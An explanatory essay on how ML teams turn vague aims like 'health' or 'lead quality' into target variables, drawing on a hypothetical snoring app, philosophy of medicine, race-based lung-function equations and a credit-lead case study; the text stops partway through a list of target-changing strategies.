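# Hidden concepts in machine learning projects: how unstated ideas of health and fairness shape data, labels and objectives

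## What a machine learning project has to decide before any training

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past cases instead of following one that a programmer wrote. For example, a program given the records of ten thousand borrowers, including who repaid, can work out a rule for estimating how likely a new applicant is to repay. The learned rule is called a model. Hospitals, banks, schools, courts and welfare offices use models to score people for health need, credit risk, academic promise or the chance of reoffending.

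None of those words has one fixed meaning. "Health need" could mean how sick someone is, how much a doctor could do for them, or how much their care is likely to cost. Before training (the step in which the program adjusts itself to the past cases), somebody has to choose a meaning, even if they do it just by picking a column in a spreadsheet. The chosen meaning is the project's conceptual commitment. Every project has one, even if nobody wrote it down, and a team can build a model that passes all its tests without noticing what the commitment was.

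### An app that tracks snoring

Suppose a small company wants to make a phone app that records people while they sleep and warns them if their snoring suggests a health problem. Loud snoring can be a sign of obstructive sleep apnea, in which the airway closes repeatedly during sleep. Doctors link the condition to high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke. The team wants to protect health, but it has not yet turned that aim into something a program can predict.

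The team wants to know whether a person's sleep is putting their health at risk, but no instrument can measure that directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) call such a thing a construct; their examples include teacher effectiveness and socioeconomic status. People can only infer a construct from things they can record, and something they record to stand in for the construct is a proxy.

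Sleep medicine already has a proxy, the apnea-hypopnea index, which is the number of breathing disturbances per hour. *Obesity, Sex, Snoring and Severity of OSA in a First Nation Community*, a study from Saskatchewan, follows the usual definitions. An apnea is a 90% drop in airflow for at least ten seconds while the chest and belly keep moving. A hypopnea is a partial version in which breathing movements shrink by 30% or more for at least ten seconds and blood oxygen falls by at least 3%. Fewer than 5 events an hour is normal, 5 to 15 is mild apnea, 15 to 30 moderate, and 30 or more severe.

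Suppose the team decides to predict whether a sleeper's index is 5 or higher. That yes-or-no quantity is the target variable. Its value for one case, such as "yes" for one volunteer's Tuesday night, is a label. The model's inputs, such as the sound recording, pulse, age and weight, are features. Training also needs an objective, a formula whose value the program makes as small or as large as it can. Here it might be the share of nights the model gets wrong. The team also needs a success criterion, the measure it uses to decide whether the app is good enough to release. A model can do well on the objective and still fail the success criterion. For example, if one volunteer in ten has apnea, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time but detects none of the people who have it.

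Problem formulation means turning a goal like "protect health" into a definite prediction task like this one. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) treats how predictions turn into decisions as part of problem formulation. A "yes" from the app could trigger a tip about sleeping on one's side or an urgent message to see a doctor. The model would be the same in both cases, but a false alarm would be much worse for the user in the second.

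### What the data can test and what they cannot

The source of the difficulty is easier to see with a little notation from *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026).

- Y* is the construct, which the data do not contain. For the app, it is whether this person's sleep endangers their health.
- U is the set of recorded outcomes: apneas per hour (U1), hypopneas per hour (U2), perhaps a questionnaire about daytime tiredness (U3).
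- Y = g(U) is the proxy target. The function g is the team's recipe for making it out of the recorded outcomes. Here, Y is "yes" if U1 + U2 is at least 5, and "no" otherwise.
- X is the set of features, and f is the model, which predicts Y from X.

The team routinely tests f by setting aside some nights that the model never saw in training, using f to predict them, and counting how often f(X) differs from Y. Testing g in the same way would require counting how often g(U) differs from Y*, but the team's table has columns for f(X) and Y and none for Y*. Sending the volunteers to a sleep specialist would probably help, but the specialist's diagnosis would still be a recorded outcome with its own definition, so it would only add a better member to U.

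In an invented example, Y agrees with Y* on 70 nights out of 100, and f agrees with Y on 95. The team sees only the second figure. At worst, the 5 nights on which f disagrees with Y are all nights when Y is right, and f agrees with Y* on 65. At best, they are all nights when Y is wrong, so f is right on those nights and agrees with Y* on 75. An f that matched Y every night would agree with Y* on exactly 70.

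The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that more data do not fix a flawed target, but only make the model better at capturing it. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that a machine can measure performance, meaning how well the model f predicts the target Y, but that people who know the field have to judge relevance, meaning how faithfully Y represents the goal Y*. In an experiment with 48 participants, those who could quickly see performance figures but got no signal about relevance drifted towards targets that were easier to predict and further from the goal.

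### Why "too many" is already a judgement

Once someone has defined a stop in breathing, the number of times a sleeper stops is a matter of fact, but someone still has to decide how many are too many. *Respiratory arousal threshold among patients with isolated sleep apnea* sets the cutoff for sleep apnea at 15 events an hour. An adult with 8 events an hour therefore has no apnea by this definition, but mild apnea by the bands in the Saskatchewan study. *Prospective Evaluation of Sleep Apnea as Manifestation of Heart Failure in Children* treats even one event an hour as abnormal, though the researchers were counting a different kind of apnea, in which the effort to breathe itself stops.

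Medical data alone can't settle where to draw the line, even if people above some number have more strokes. If the risk climbs gradually, where to start warning people depends on how bad it is to miss a sick person compared with worrying a well one. Even if the risk jumped suddenly at some number, anything above it would be "too many" only on the assumption that strokes are worth avoiding. That assumption is easy to overlook because nobody disputes it.

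Philosophers call words like "healthy" thick, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick concepts such as cruel, generous and selfish with thin ones such as good, bad, right and wrong, which evaluate but describe very little. Calling an act selfish, for example, criticises it and also implies that the person put themselves ahead of others. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label in 1985, wrote that such concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". *Making Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the values inside IQ tests and machine learning benchmarks, counts health as a thick concept, since the word describes an organism's state and also rates that state as desirable or not.

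Philosophers still disagree about whether evaluation is part of what a thick word means, or whether the word is descriptive and people just tend to praise and blame with it. Somebody who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" can agree that an act was an overt sexual display and still not condemn it, which looks like evidence that the description can stand alone. The app's team can leave this question open, because an app that tells its user "your sleep is unhealthy, see a doctor" is recommending something on either account.

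It matters more to the team whether the descriptive and evaluative sides of a thick concept can be separated at all. The function g is an attempt to separate them, because it has to pick out the unhealthy nights from recorded events alone. If they can't be separated, g will probably go wrong on cases the team never thought of, however carefully they write it.

Thick words, which both describe and judge, cause the most trouble when people take them as neutral. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "descriptive masquerade" for this. Its example is obesity, which people treat as a neutral descriptor although it carries judgements about discipline, responsibility and worth. A snoring app may well include obesity as a data field.

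### Evidence about a proxy: construct validity

Nobody can check g against Y*, but a team can still collect evidence for and against g. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts and insist that it is always a matter of degree. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, a software package for assessing how models treat different groups, rephrases the parts as questions, and the table lists similar questions for the snoring app.

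| Part | Question | For the snoring app |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | A person who wakes up gasping every night should not get a perfect score. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A count of breathing pauses leaves out how rested the person feels. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Scores should roughly match the results of an overnight study in a sleep clinic. |
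| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct by accident? | Scores that rise and fall exactly with body weight would suggest that the app measures weight. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | People with worse scores should more often turn out to have high blood pressure. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support interesting claims about the construct? | If alcohol disturbs breathing at night, scores should be worse after a party. |
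| Consequential validity | What happens once people use it? | A reassuring score could keep a sick person away from the doctor. |

To check a measure's content validity, a team should ask whether people agree on what the construct is, whether the measure includes the right ingredients, and whether it combines them in the right way. People do not agree on what health is, and theories of it differ a good deal. The apnea-hypopnea index has a known weakness in how it combines its ingredients. *Beyond the Apnea-Hypopnea Index*, a review, explains that a ten-second partial blockage with a small dip in oxygen adds as much to the index as a sixty-second complete blockage that deprives the body of oxygen and raises blood pressure.

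The same review gives evidence on predictive validity. Across a population, the index is associated with heart and metabolic disease, but for an individual patient it is a less reliable guide than measures that include the depth and duration of oxygen loss. This limitation matters for an app because it warns individuals.

Predictive validity is also easy to confuse with the ordinary test of f on unseen nights, which shows whether the model can reproduce the index. Predictive validity depends on whether the index is related to blood pressure, strokes or other expected effects of endangered health. A model can reproduce the index perfectly even if the index predicts those effects badly.

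Jacobs and Wallach treat reliability, the idea that similar inputs should give similar results, separately. They describe the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year. A sleep app whose scores swing like this from night to night has the same problem, unless something about the sleeper changed. Researchers now apply this framework to newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, examines language models used as judges.

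### How a commitment stays hidden

All of these checks assume that somebody knows what the commitment is. Often nobody does, and there are three common reasons.

Sometimes a team never defines the word behind its labels. The snoring team agrees that the app should flag "bad nights" and hires twenty students to listen to recordings and tick a box. Each student ticks according to their own idea of bad, so the labels look like data but don't share a definition. Using a language model instead makes the labels more uniform but the definition no clearer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when researchers have a model label posts as "toxic", the model's interpretation of the word becomes part of the dataset, and later analyses treat it as the truth. *A Relation between Obstructive Sleep Apnea in Pregnancy*, a systematic review, found that some medical studies set a threshold of five events an hour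 without precisely defining an event.

In other projects, the definition came with the data and the team never examined it. Social scientists traditionally define a construct before collecting data to measure it. Data scientists, as Guerdan and colleagues observe, mostly have to use data that someone else collected for another purpose. In a public dataset from the US Federal Reserve that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes, "default" on a loan covers anyone who was 90 days late on at least one account, and also anyone with a new collection account or public record item. The definitions that come with sleep recordings vary too. Some of the pregnancy studies counted drops in oxygen of 4%, others 3%, and one followed the standard scoring manual without specifying which of its two definitions of hypopnea it used. A team that merges such datasets trains its app on two definitions of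 illness.

A project can state its definition openly without having compared it with another. The documentation for COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach point out that this counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing COMPAS with other tools that rely on arrests would not expose the problem, since they would all tend to agree. Exposing it requires applying a different definition to the same people. The sleep studies with cut-offs of 5 and 15 both state them openly, and a team that copied either one would have a documented definition. But it would have to apply both cut-offs to the same nights to find out how many of its users, like the sleeper with 8 events an hour, are ill under one and well under the other.

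## What "health" can mean, and what each meaning asks of a project

A sleeper whose breathing falters 8 times an hour is ill by one published cutoff and well by another. To choose between the cutoffs, a team needs some idea of what health is, and philosophers of medicine have proposed several. Naturalists hold that health is a biological fact, while normativists hold that calling somebody healthy always involves a judgement about what is good for people. According to Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded in social justice alone*, more and more authors now defend hybrids of the two. One example is Jerome Wakefield's view that a disorder is a malfunction that also does harm.

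### Health as normal function

The best-known naturalist is the philosopher Christopher Boorse. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, treats health as the absence of disease, and builds up to a definition of disease in four steps:

1. A reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, namely one age group of one sex of one species.
2. The normal function of a body part is whatever it typically contributes, in that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound, because the pumping is what keeps the animal alive.
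3. An organism is healthy if each part is ready to do its normal work, when the occasion arises, at least as efficiently as is typical in the class.
4. A disease is an internal state that pushes some function below that typical efficiency.

A biologist could in principle establish all of this by measurement, so Boorse considers the theory value-free. Whether to treat a disease is a separate question. Doctors prescribe contraceptives without regarding fertility as a disease, and cowpox was a disease even when catching it protected people from smallpox. Being short can make life worse than a mild allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease.

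Sleep apnea fits this account well. Keeping the airway open at night is a function, and some people's airways do it much worse than is typical for their age and sex. Snoring is a less clear case. Boorse separates a disease from something that merely tends to produce one. For example, having an appendix makes appendicitis possible but isn't a disease. If loud snoring without any blockage only raises the chance of later disease, it is unhealthy in the way that smoking is. The app's team has to decide whether its target variable records a malfunction that night or a risk of later disease.

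Rarity alone doesn't make a condition unhealthy on Boorse's account. Red hair is unusual and perfectly healthy, and so is the exceptional heart of a long-distance runner. Likewise, a baby with Down syndrome or spina bifida doesn't count as unhealthy just because few babies have the condition. Boorse does count spina bifida as a disease, but only because it impairs function. A team that missed this point might build an anomaly detector, a program that flags any case unlike the rest, and it would wrongly flag the runner's heart as unhealthy.

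Many disabled people would still object to the label. Boorse answers that it implies nothing about how good a life is. In his later version, which *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* (2024) reproduces, he writes "pathological condition" instead of "disease". That may work in a philosophy journal, but an app's users will probably still hear "unhealthy" as a criticism.

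Boorse concedes that exactly how far below average disease begins is a matter of convention. He thinks this rarely matters, since most diseases are unusual by any reasonable standard. But whether the sleeper with 8 events an hour is ill depends on that convention.

Some diseases, such as tooth decay, are so common that they are typical. Boorse therefore also counts damage from the environment as disease, even when the whole reference class has it. He doesn't count decline as disease if it has internal causes and is typical of an age group. If breathing disturbances increase with age for internal reasons, the number of disturbances that indicates disease at 30 could be normal at 80. Boorse admits that some medical authorities disagree with him about ageing.

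Hausman (2014), who considers the theory close to the truth, adds that the comparison requires a benchmark environment. For the app, somebody would have to decide whether a night at high altitude or after six drinks is a fair test of an airway.

### Why age and sex, but not smoking or obesity

Suppose a man in his fifties with obesity stops or nearly stops breathing 12 times an hour. The app flags anyone more than 2 standard deviations worse than the average of their reference class. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around an average. The figures in the table are invented.

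| Reference class | Average | Standard deviation | (12 − average) ÷ standard deviation | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Men in their fifties | 5 | 3 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Men in their fifties with obesity | 10 | 5 | 0.4 | No |

Boorse would use the second row. Most doctors would reject the third because it compares the man with other people who have apnea, so his own apnea counts as normal. It is unclear whether a naturalist can justify rejecting it.

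Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse's theory of health does not justify its choice of reference classes, the groups within which it judges what is normal. She grants that the theory needs such classes, since a testosterone level that is normal in a man suggests disease in a woman. But it can't allow every class. A damaged liver is typical among very heavy drinkers, so it would count as healthy if they were a reference class. Boorse can't exclude them on the grounds that heavy drinking makes people ill, because he would be using the difference between health and disease to define that same difference. He needs some other fact that justifies classes based on age and sex but not on drinking.

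Boorse defines a reference class as a "natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", and Kingma examines each part of the phrase in turn. If "natural" means occurring in nature, diseases are natural too. If it means common, short-sighted people qualify and queen bees don't. If it means a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone defines it, people with Down's syndrome have as good a claim as men, since both groups share visible features with a genetic cause.

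Uniformity can't define health either, because people with the same genetic syndrome often resemble each other closely, which is how doctors recognise the syndrome. Defining health by design would count Huntington's disease as healthy if design means whatever the genes specify, and sickle-cell anaemia if it means whatever natural selection maintains.

Kingma then imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in adding sexual orientation as a reference class. Under Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function among men in general. Boorse accepts this result, and adds that a disease need not be bad or need treatment. Under the rival theory, homosexuality is normal for its class and therefore healthy. Both theories use the same facts about the same people, so whether homosexuality is a disease depends on whether sexual orientation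 is a proper reference class. Kingma concludes that choosing the reference classes is a value judgement, although the theory needs no further value judgements after that choice.

Boorse replied in 2014 that he was analysing the concept doctors use, and that the rival concepts exist only in philosophers' minds. Osteoporosis, the thinning of bones, is a problem for this reply. Boorse's rule compares each patient with people of the same age and sex, but in 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) defined osteoporosis as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Doctors therefore compare a woman of 75 with young women, and since 2007 the WHO has used young women as the standard for older men as well. The reason for using a younger group was practical. Bones thin with age and fractures become more likely, so a comparison with other 75-year-olds would make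 many of the people most likely to break a hip look normal.

Boorse acknowledges this case and suggests that old age may not be a genuine life stage, which would make young adults the right comparison for everyone. But he recognizes that menopause would then be pathological too. His suggestion also doesn't explain why doctors compare men with women.

Another defence admits only natural classes whose shared features don't lower survival and reproduction below the average for the species. This would exclude heavy drinkers, but Kingma (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, points out that it would also exclude men, who die younger than women in nearly all societies. Werkhoven (2020), a naturalist who finds Boorse's own reply unconvincing, argues that Kingma demands too much and that people can choose between rival theories of health without appealing to values. *Health as a Secondary Property*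 takes a middle position, accepting that there is no objective reason to use age and sex rather than postcode or hair colour, but denying that this makes disease a matter of values.

Kingma shows that Boorse's three words don't pick out the right classes, but not that no fact could. A naturalist can therefore keep looking for one, though this is little help to a team that has to ship an app. *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* (2021) describes a later paper in which Kingma lists four places where values might enter: ordinary speech, the theoretical definition, the way of measuring malfunction, and the reasons for measuring it that way. A software team mostly works on the last two. Even if Boorse is right about the definition, the team still has to choose a comparison group and justify the choice.

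### Race in lung-function tests

Boorse's formal definition mentions only age and sex, but he adds that in some contexts, perhaps even in medicine, race would also have to be a factor. Doctors have included race in lung testing.

In a lung-function test, the patient blows into a spirometer, which measures how much air comes out and how quickly. Tall young people blow out more than short old ones, so the software compares each result with the value that a reference equation predicts for someone similar. The equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative published in 2012, known as GLI-2012, use race as well as age, sex and height. They generally predict less air for a Black patient than for a White patient of the same age, sex and height, so the same result can count as normal for the Black patient and impaired for the White patient. Harvard Medical School's *New analysis estimates the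 effects of race-neutral lung function testing on patients* quotes Raj Manrai as saying that this is known to obscure how ill many people are. In 2022 the initiative introduced GLI-Global, which leaves race out.

Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated the effects of switching to race-neutral equations. They used data on 369,077 people from sources including a US health survey, the US transplant network and the UK Biobank, and scaled the results to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete the test properly. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Assessing Race-Neutral Tests for Lung Function* lists how many people the change might reclassify.

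| What would change | People affected |
|---|---|
| Classification of lung impairment | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.16 million |
| Eligibility for certain jobs | 2.28 million |
| Severity grade of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 2.05 million |
| Military disability compensation | 413,000 |

Switching to race-neutral lung function equations would affect racial groups differently. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, diagnoses of nonobstructive impairment (reduced breathing capacity without narrowed airways) would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. For obstructive impairment, which includes asthma, Managed Healthcare Executive's *How Switching to Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations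 Would Affect Disease Classification* reports 110,000 more cases among Black people, 349,000 more among Hispanic people and 2.1 million more among White people.

A diagnosis can also put the patient at a disadvantage. The researchers also counted people whom the test would disqualify from firefighting. A reclassification that gets one Black patient a disability payment could make another ineligible for a job.

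Physician's Weekly's *Researchers Compare Race-Based, Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations* (2024) reports that the two sets of equations predict respiratory outcomes about equally well. A team that chose its reference class by predictive accuracy alone would have little reason to prefer either, even though 12.5 million classifications depend on the choice.

Other evidence does favour the race-neutral equations. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) followed patients over time. Black patients whom GLI-Global reclassified from normal to abnormal had a similar course to Black patients who were abnormal under both sets of equations. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal resembled those who were normal under both. These results, though from a single centre, are a good reason to think that the new classifications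 are right. That conclusion also requires researchers to assume, sensibly, that the later course of a patient's lung function shows who was really impaired.

Boorse's theory gives another argument against the adjustment. He counts environmental damage as disease even when it is typical of a class, so a norm should not treat such damage as normal. If dirty air or poverty explains part of the difference in average lung function between groups, a separate norm for Black patients makes the damage look healthy.

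The effect is large in ordinary clinics too. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023) found that GLI-Global raised the disease severity grade for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of White patients. Almost no patients in either group moved in the opposite direction. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026), a laboratory replaced its older equations for total lung capacity with the initiative's. The change turned 34.2% of Black patients' results from normal to abnormal, compared with 5.4% of White patients' results.

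Practice is changing slowly. The American Thoracic Society's *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of* lung-function testing describes the society's work to speed adoption of GLI-Global. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* says the hospital group and the University of California, San Francisco have both switched. It also describes a 2025 article that calls for remedies for patients whose disability ratings were too low under the old equations. Some spirometers still use the old values, which James Diao attributes partly to inertia.

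In November 2026, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* reported that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions were abandoning race-based tools in general. Two months earlier, Europa Press' *Un consenso internacional fija los 10 factores que deben registrarse* reported that 27 experts had agreed on ten factors to record in every spirometer test of lung function. So even as institutions drop race, specialists are still working out what a doctor should know about a patient before calling a result normal.

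### Could machine learning find the reference classes?

If values enter Boorse's theory through the choice of reference classes, perhaps a program could choose the classes instead. It could group millions of people using every available measurement, without being programmed to treat age or sex as important.

Supervised learning makes the plan circular because the program learns from labelled cases. Somebody has to label people healthy or diseased before the program can learn what separates them, so the labels already contain the concept that the reference classes were meant to help define. Choosing the measurements at random doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the set to draw from.

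Unsupervised learning needs no labels. A clustering program, for example, groups people with similar measurements. But programmers still decide which measurements to include, how to scale them against each other, and often how many groups to look for. Kingma's objection to uniformity raises a larger problem. Given enough blood tests, the program could find a cluster of women and a cluster of heavy drinkers with damaged livers, but the clustering would give no reason to treat the women as a reference class and the drinkers as patients.

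A defender of Boorse would do better to train the program on the goals his theory already contains. The label "died within ten years" presupposes no idea of health, and the program could keep whichever classes predict it best. But heavy drinking predicts death, so this method would probably admit heavy drinkers as a class. The lung equations also show that two sets of classes can predict about equally well and still give different results for millions of people.

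Statisticians have made progress on a related problem with a similar name, the reference class problem. A person's estimated chance of a stroke depends on which group of similar people the estimate is based on. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), by Alexander Tolbert and a co-author, argues that statistical tools can reduce this problem for predictions about many people at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. The snoring app's team could use such tools to estimate risk, but they would still have to decide which sleepers to call healthy.

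### Health as ability or well-being

Normativists don't have to keep values out, so they can define health by what matters to people. They then have to say what does.

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to reach one's vital goals, meaning what a person needs for a minimum of lasting happiness. By this definition, a woman too tired to do her job is in poor health even if all her organs function typically. Thomas Schramme objects with the example of an ambitious athlete who never succeeds professionally. The athlete may be miserable, but it would be odd to call them unhealthy. Nordenfelt can reply that a strong desire isn't enough to make something a vital goal, and that most people can reach minimal happiness without professional success in sport. However, his definition doesn't give a project a list of goals to measure.

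The WHO's 1948 constitution defines health more ambitiously, as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being", and adds that being free of disease is not enough. Taken literally, this makes almost everyone unhealthy almost all the time, since even a cold or a quarrel with a neighbour falls short of it, so a doctor can't use it to decide who needs help first. Its defenders can say that it was meant as an aim for governments, not a test for individuals. That seems fair, but a machine learning project does need a test for individuals. A team that copies the WHO's definition into its documentation will still have to choose a proxy, and almost any proxy will fit the definition.

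Boorse has a deeper objection to defining health as more than the absence of disease. Curing a disease always moves a person towards normal function, but people can improve beyond that in many directions, some of which conflict. For example, nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their body allows. Somebody has to decide which kind of excellence is worth having, and medicine can't settle that.

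The capability approach avoids some of this by requiring only a sufficient level of ability. Sridhar Venkatapuram defines health as a person's real ability to carry out a set of basic activities that make up a minimally dignified life in the modern world. Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes life, bodily integrity, affiliation with other people and play, each with a threshold. The disappointed athlete is presumably above every threshold, but a man too exhausted to see his friends may be below the one for affiliation.

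Other supporters of the approach dispute Nussbaum's list, and it isn't obvious who has the right to write one. One answer is to let each community draw up its own list through public discussion, but then two communities could classify the same person differently.

A broad definition can also make causes harder to study. If living in fear of violence counts as poor health by definition, a study that finds poor health in a dangerous neighbourhood hasn't shown that danger makes people ill.

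### The snoring app under two definitions

One team might build the snoring app with Boorse's definition and another with the capability definition. This hypothetical comparison is an illustration, not evidence about how real teams behave. To get that evidence, researchers would have to give several teams the same brief, assign the definitions at random and compare the apps.

The first difference is in problem formulation. Boorse's team predicts whether the sleeper's airway closes more often than is typical for their age and sex. The capability team wants to know whether people sleep well enough to work, look after their children and enjoy themselves, so its target variable might come from a questionnaire or a test of alertness. A night-shift worker who has no apnea but gets four hours of sleep in a noisy flat would count as healthy in the first app and unwell in the second. The capability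 team might decide that snoring is the wrong thing to track.

For its data, Boorse's team needs recordings, ages and sexes, and a sample of sleepers to establish what is typical. Boorse noticed that textbooks often take their normal values from the average healthy person rather than the average person. The sample is hard to choose because leaving out people with apnea means using an idea of health to create the norm, while keeping them in lets a common illness shift it.

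The capability team will want to know about working hours, housing and friendships. It may have to use proxies, such as a person's type of insurance for their social position, and data from social networks would miss people who are rarely online. Boorse's definition is often better for privacy because it requires fewer facts about people's lives, but not always. A project using it might record someone's bedroom all night, which would reveal more than five questions about daytime tiredness.

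The models could have the same features. If a person's postcode helps to predict apnea, Boorse's team can use it, because his definition restricts only what counts as disease, not what a team may use to predict it. The definitions make more difference to the target. Boorse's team has one number and one cutoff, while the capability team has several abilities with a threshold for each. The capability team can't add up the scores, because a high score for mobility would then cancel out a complete lack of friends, but it could flag a person who falls below any one threshold.

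Some of the capabilities, such as being able to play, are also very hard to measure. Boorse's team will therefore probably report better accuracy. But each team measures accuracy against its own target, so the higher figure wouldn't show that the Boorse team's app detects poor health better. The broader definition doesn't guarantee a fairer app either. A questionnaire about tiredness could easily miss people who are used to being tired and no longer mention it.

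Lastly, the two teams' apps would tell people different things. Boorse's team can report that a user's breathing is worse than is typical for their age and sex. By his theory the diagnosis ends there, and "see a doctor" is a judgement the team has to defend separately. The capability team's app could suggest a different shift or a quieter bedroom, and if many users in one district slept badly, the team might take the matter to the local council. The team would also have a reason to ask users which abilities they most want to protect, because its definition of health doesn't settle that.

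## Turning an aim into a target variable

The two imaginary snoring-app teams started from a definition of health and derived a target from it. Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022), who also use a snoring app as their example in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, assume that real teams do something similar. On their premise, a team always has some understanding of its key concept, even if only a tacit one, and this understanding drives its decisions about data, metrics and models.

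Researchers who have watched and interviewed data scientists report that a team often starts with a vaguely worded aim and existing data, then changes the target as it learns what it can predict from the data.

### How a "good" lead became a credit score above 500

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) follow one such project inside a large American e-commerce company. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit scores or little credit history. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. A project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

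Nobody had settled what quality meant. Some of the staff judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which they took to mean that the dealer could finance the purchase. Since dealers approve loans in different ways, the first target was whether a particular dealer would finance a particular person, and the model would match people to dealers.

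CarCorp didn't have the data for this. It had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which people they had approved, and dealers had little reason to do so. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

Credit scores were the obvious candidate because dealers rely on them, but US law prevented CarCorp from getting anyone's exact score without consent. It had only approximate ranges, bought from other companies or reported by applicants, and only for about a tenth of its leads. The new task was to predict the range for the rest.

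The ranges didn't line up. One supplier might use 476 to 525, for example, and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested sorting everyone into two groups, above 500 and below, because market research and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The team then defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500. The cutoff had some basis in how dealers behave, but the team adopted it when it did because it made the labels easier to clean up.

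Even this was too hard to predict. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, which straddles the cutoff, and the models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which side they were on. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying commercial credit data but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

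The change of target would have mattered to applicants. With matching, CarCorp could have sent an applicant with a score of 480 to a dealer willing to lend at that score, whereas under the cutoff no dealer would have heard of them. Still, Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer. A matching model learns from dealers' past decisions and so repeats any prejudice in them, while a cutoff might lead dealers to consider people they would otherwise have passed over. Nobody at the company explicitly debated this. According to Passi and Barocas, business requirements, the available data and the type of task shaped the target far more than moral commitments did.

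The new target also changed how people understood the project. When a business analyst explained why it had failed, he said it was hard to tell one low credit score from another because people have bad credit for thousands of different reasons. He no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining quality.

But in every definition that Passi and Barocas record, a lead's quality depended on its value to the dealer, not on whether the loan would be good for the borrower. This is unsurprising because the dealers were CarCorp's customers, but it is still a conceptual commitment.

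This is a single project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the work of defining the problem was especially visible. They report similar dynamics in the company's other projects. A team with better data would probably have had less reason to keep changing its target.

### What data scientists weigh against validity

Guerdan and colleagues looked for the same behaviour across many projects. In late 2023 they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. Each described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one. In the health care scenario, the task was to build a model to find emergency patients with high "medical acuity". The candidate target variables included admission to hospital, death in hospital and a stay of 12 hours or more.

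The interviewees typically tried a target on the data they had, looked at the results and adjusted it. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, a term that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used for making do with whatever is at hand. They found that data scientists judge a target by five criteria:

- validity, or how well the target captures the construct
- predictive performance, or how accurately a model can predict it
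- simplicity, or how easy it is to explain and maintain
- portability, or how easily other institutions or regions can use it
- resource requirements, or what it costs to set up and keep going.

Data scientists often gave up some validity to meet another criterion. One who built essay-scoring software considered a model with several targets, which would have been more valid, but abandoned it because the code was unreliable. Another combined several outcomes into a measure of student "engagement". Engineers and product managers distrusted the measure whenever it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked, so the data scientist went back to single outcomes that the engineers and managers accepted as hard data. In a veterinary project, the team settled for less detailed health information so that its model would work in different clinics.

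Convenience wasn't always the reason for choosing a less valid measure. A data scientist at an online maths tutoring company could have improved its models by testing pupils more often, but opposed this on the reasonable moral ground that tests take time away from lessons.

### Five ways to change a target

When a target did badly on one of these criteria, the interviewees used one of five strategies to change it.

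Piggybacking means reusing a target from an earlier project. One interviewee, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. Reusing a target saves time and makes results comparable, but the new team also adopts the old team's idea of a successful student. The essay-scoring developer ran into another problem after borrowing a standard measure of accuracy that didn't suit the software.

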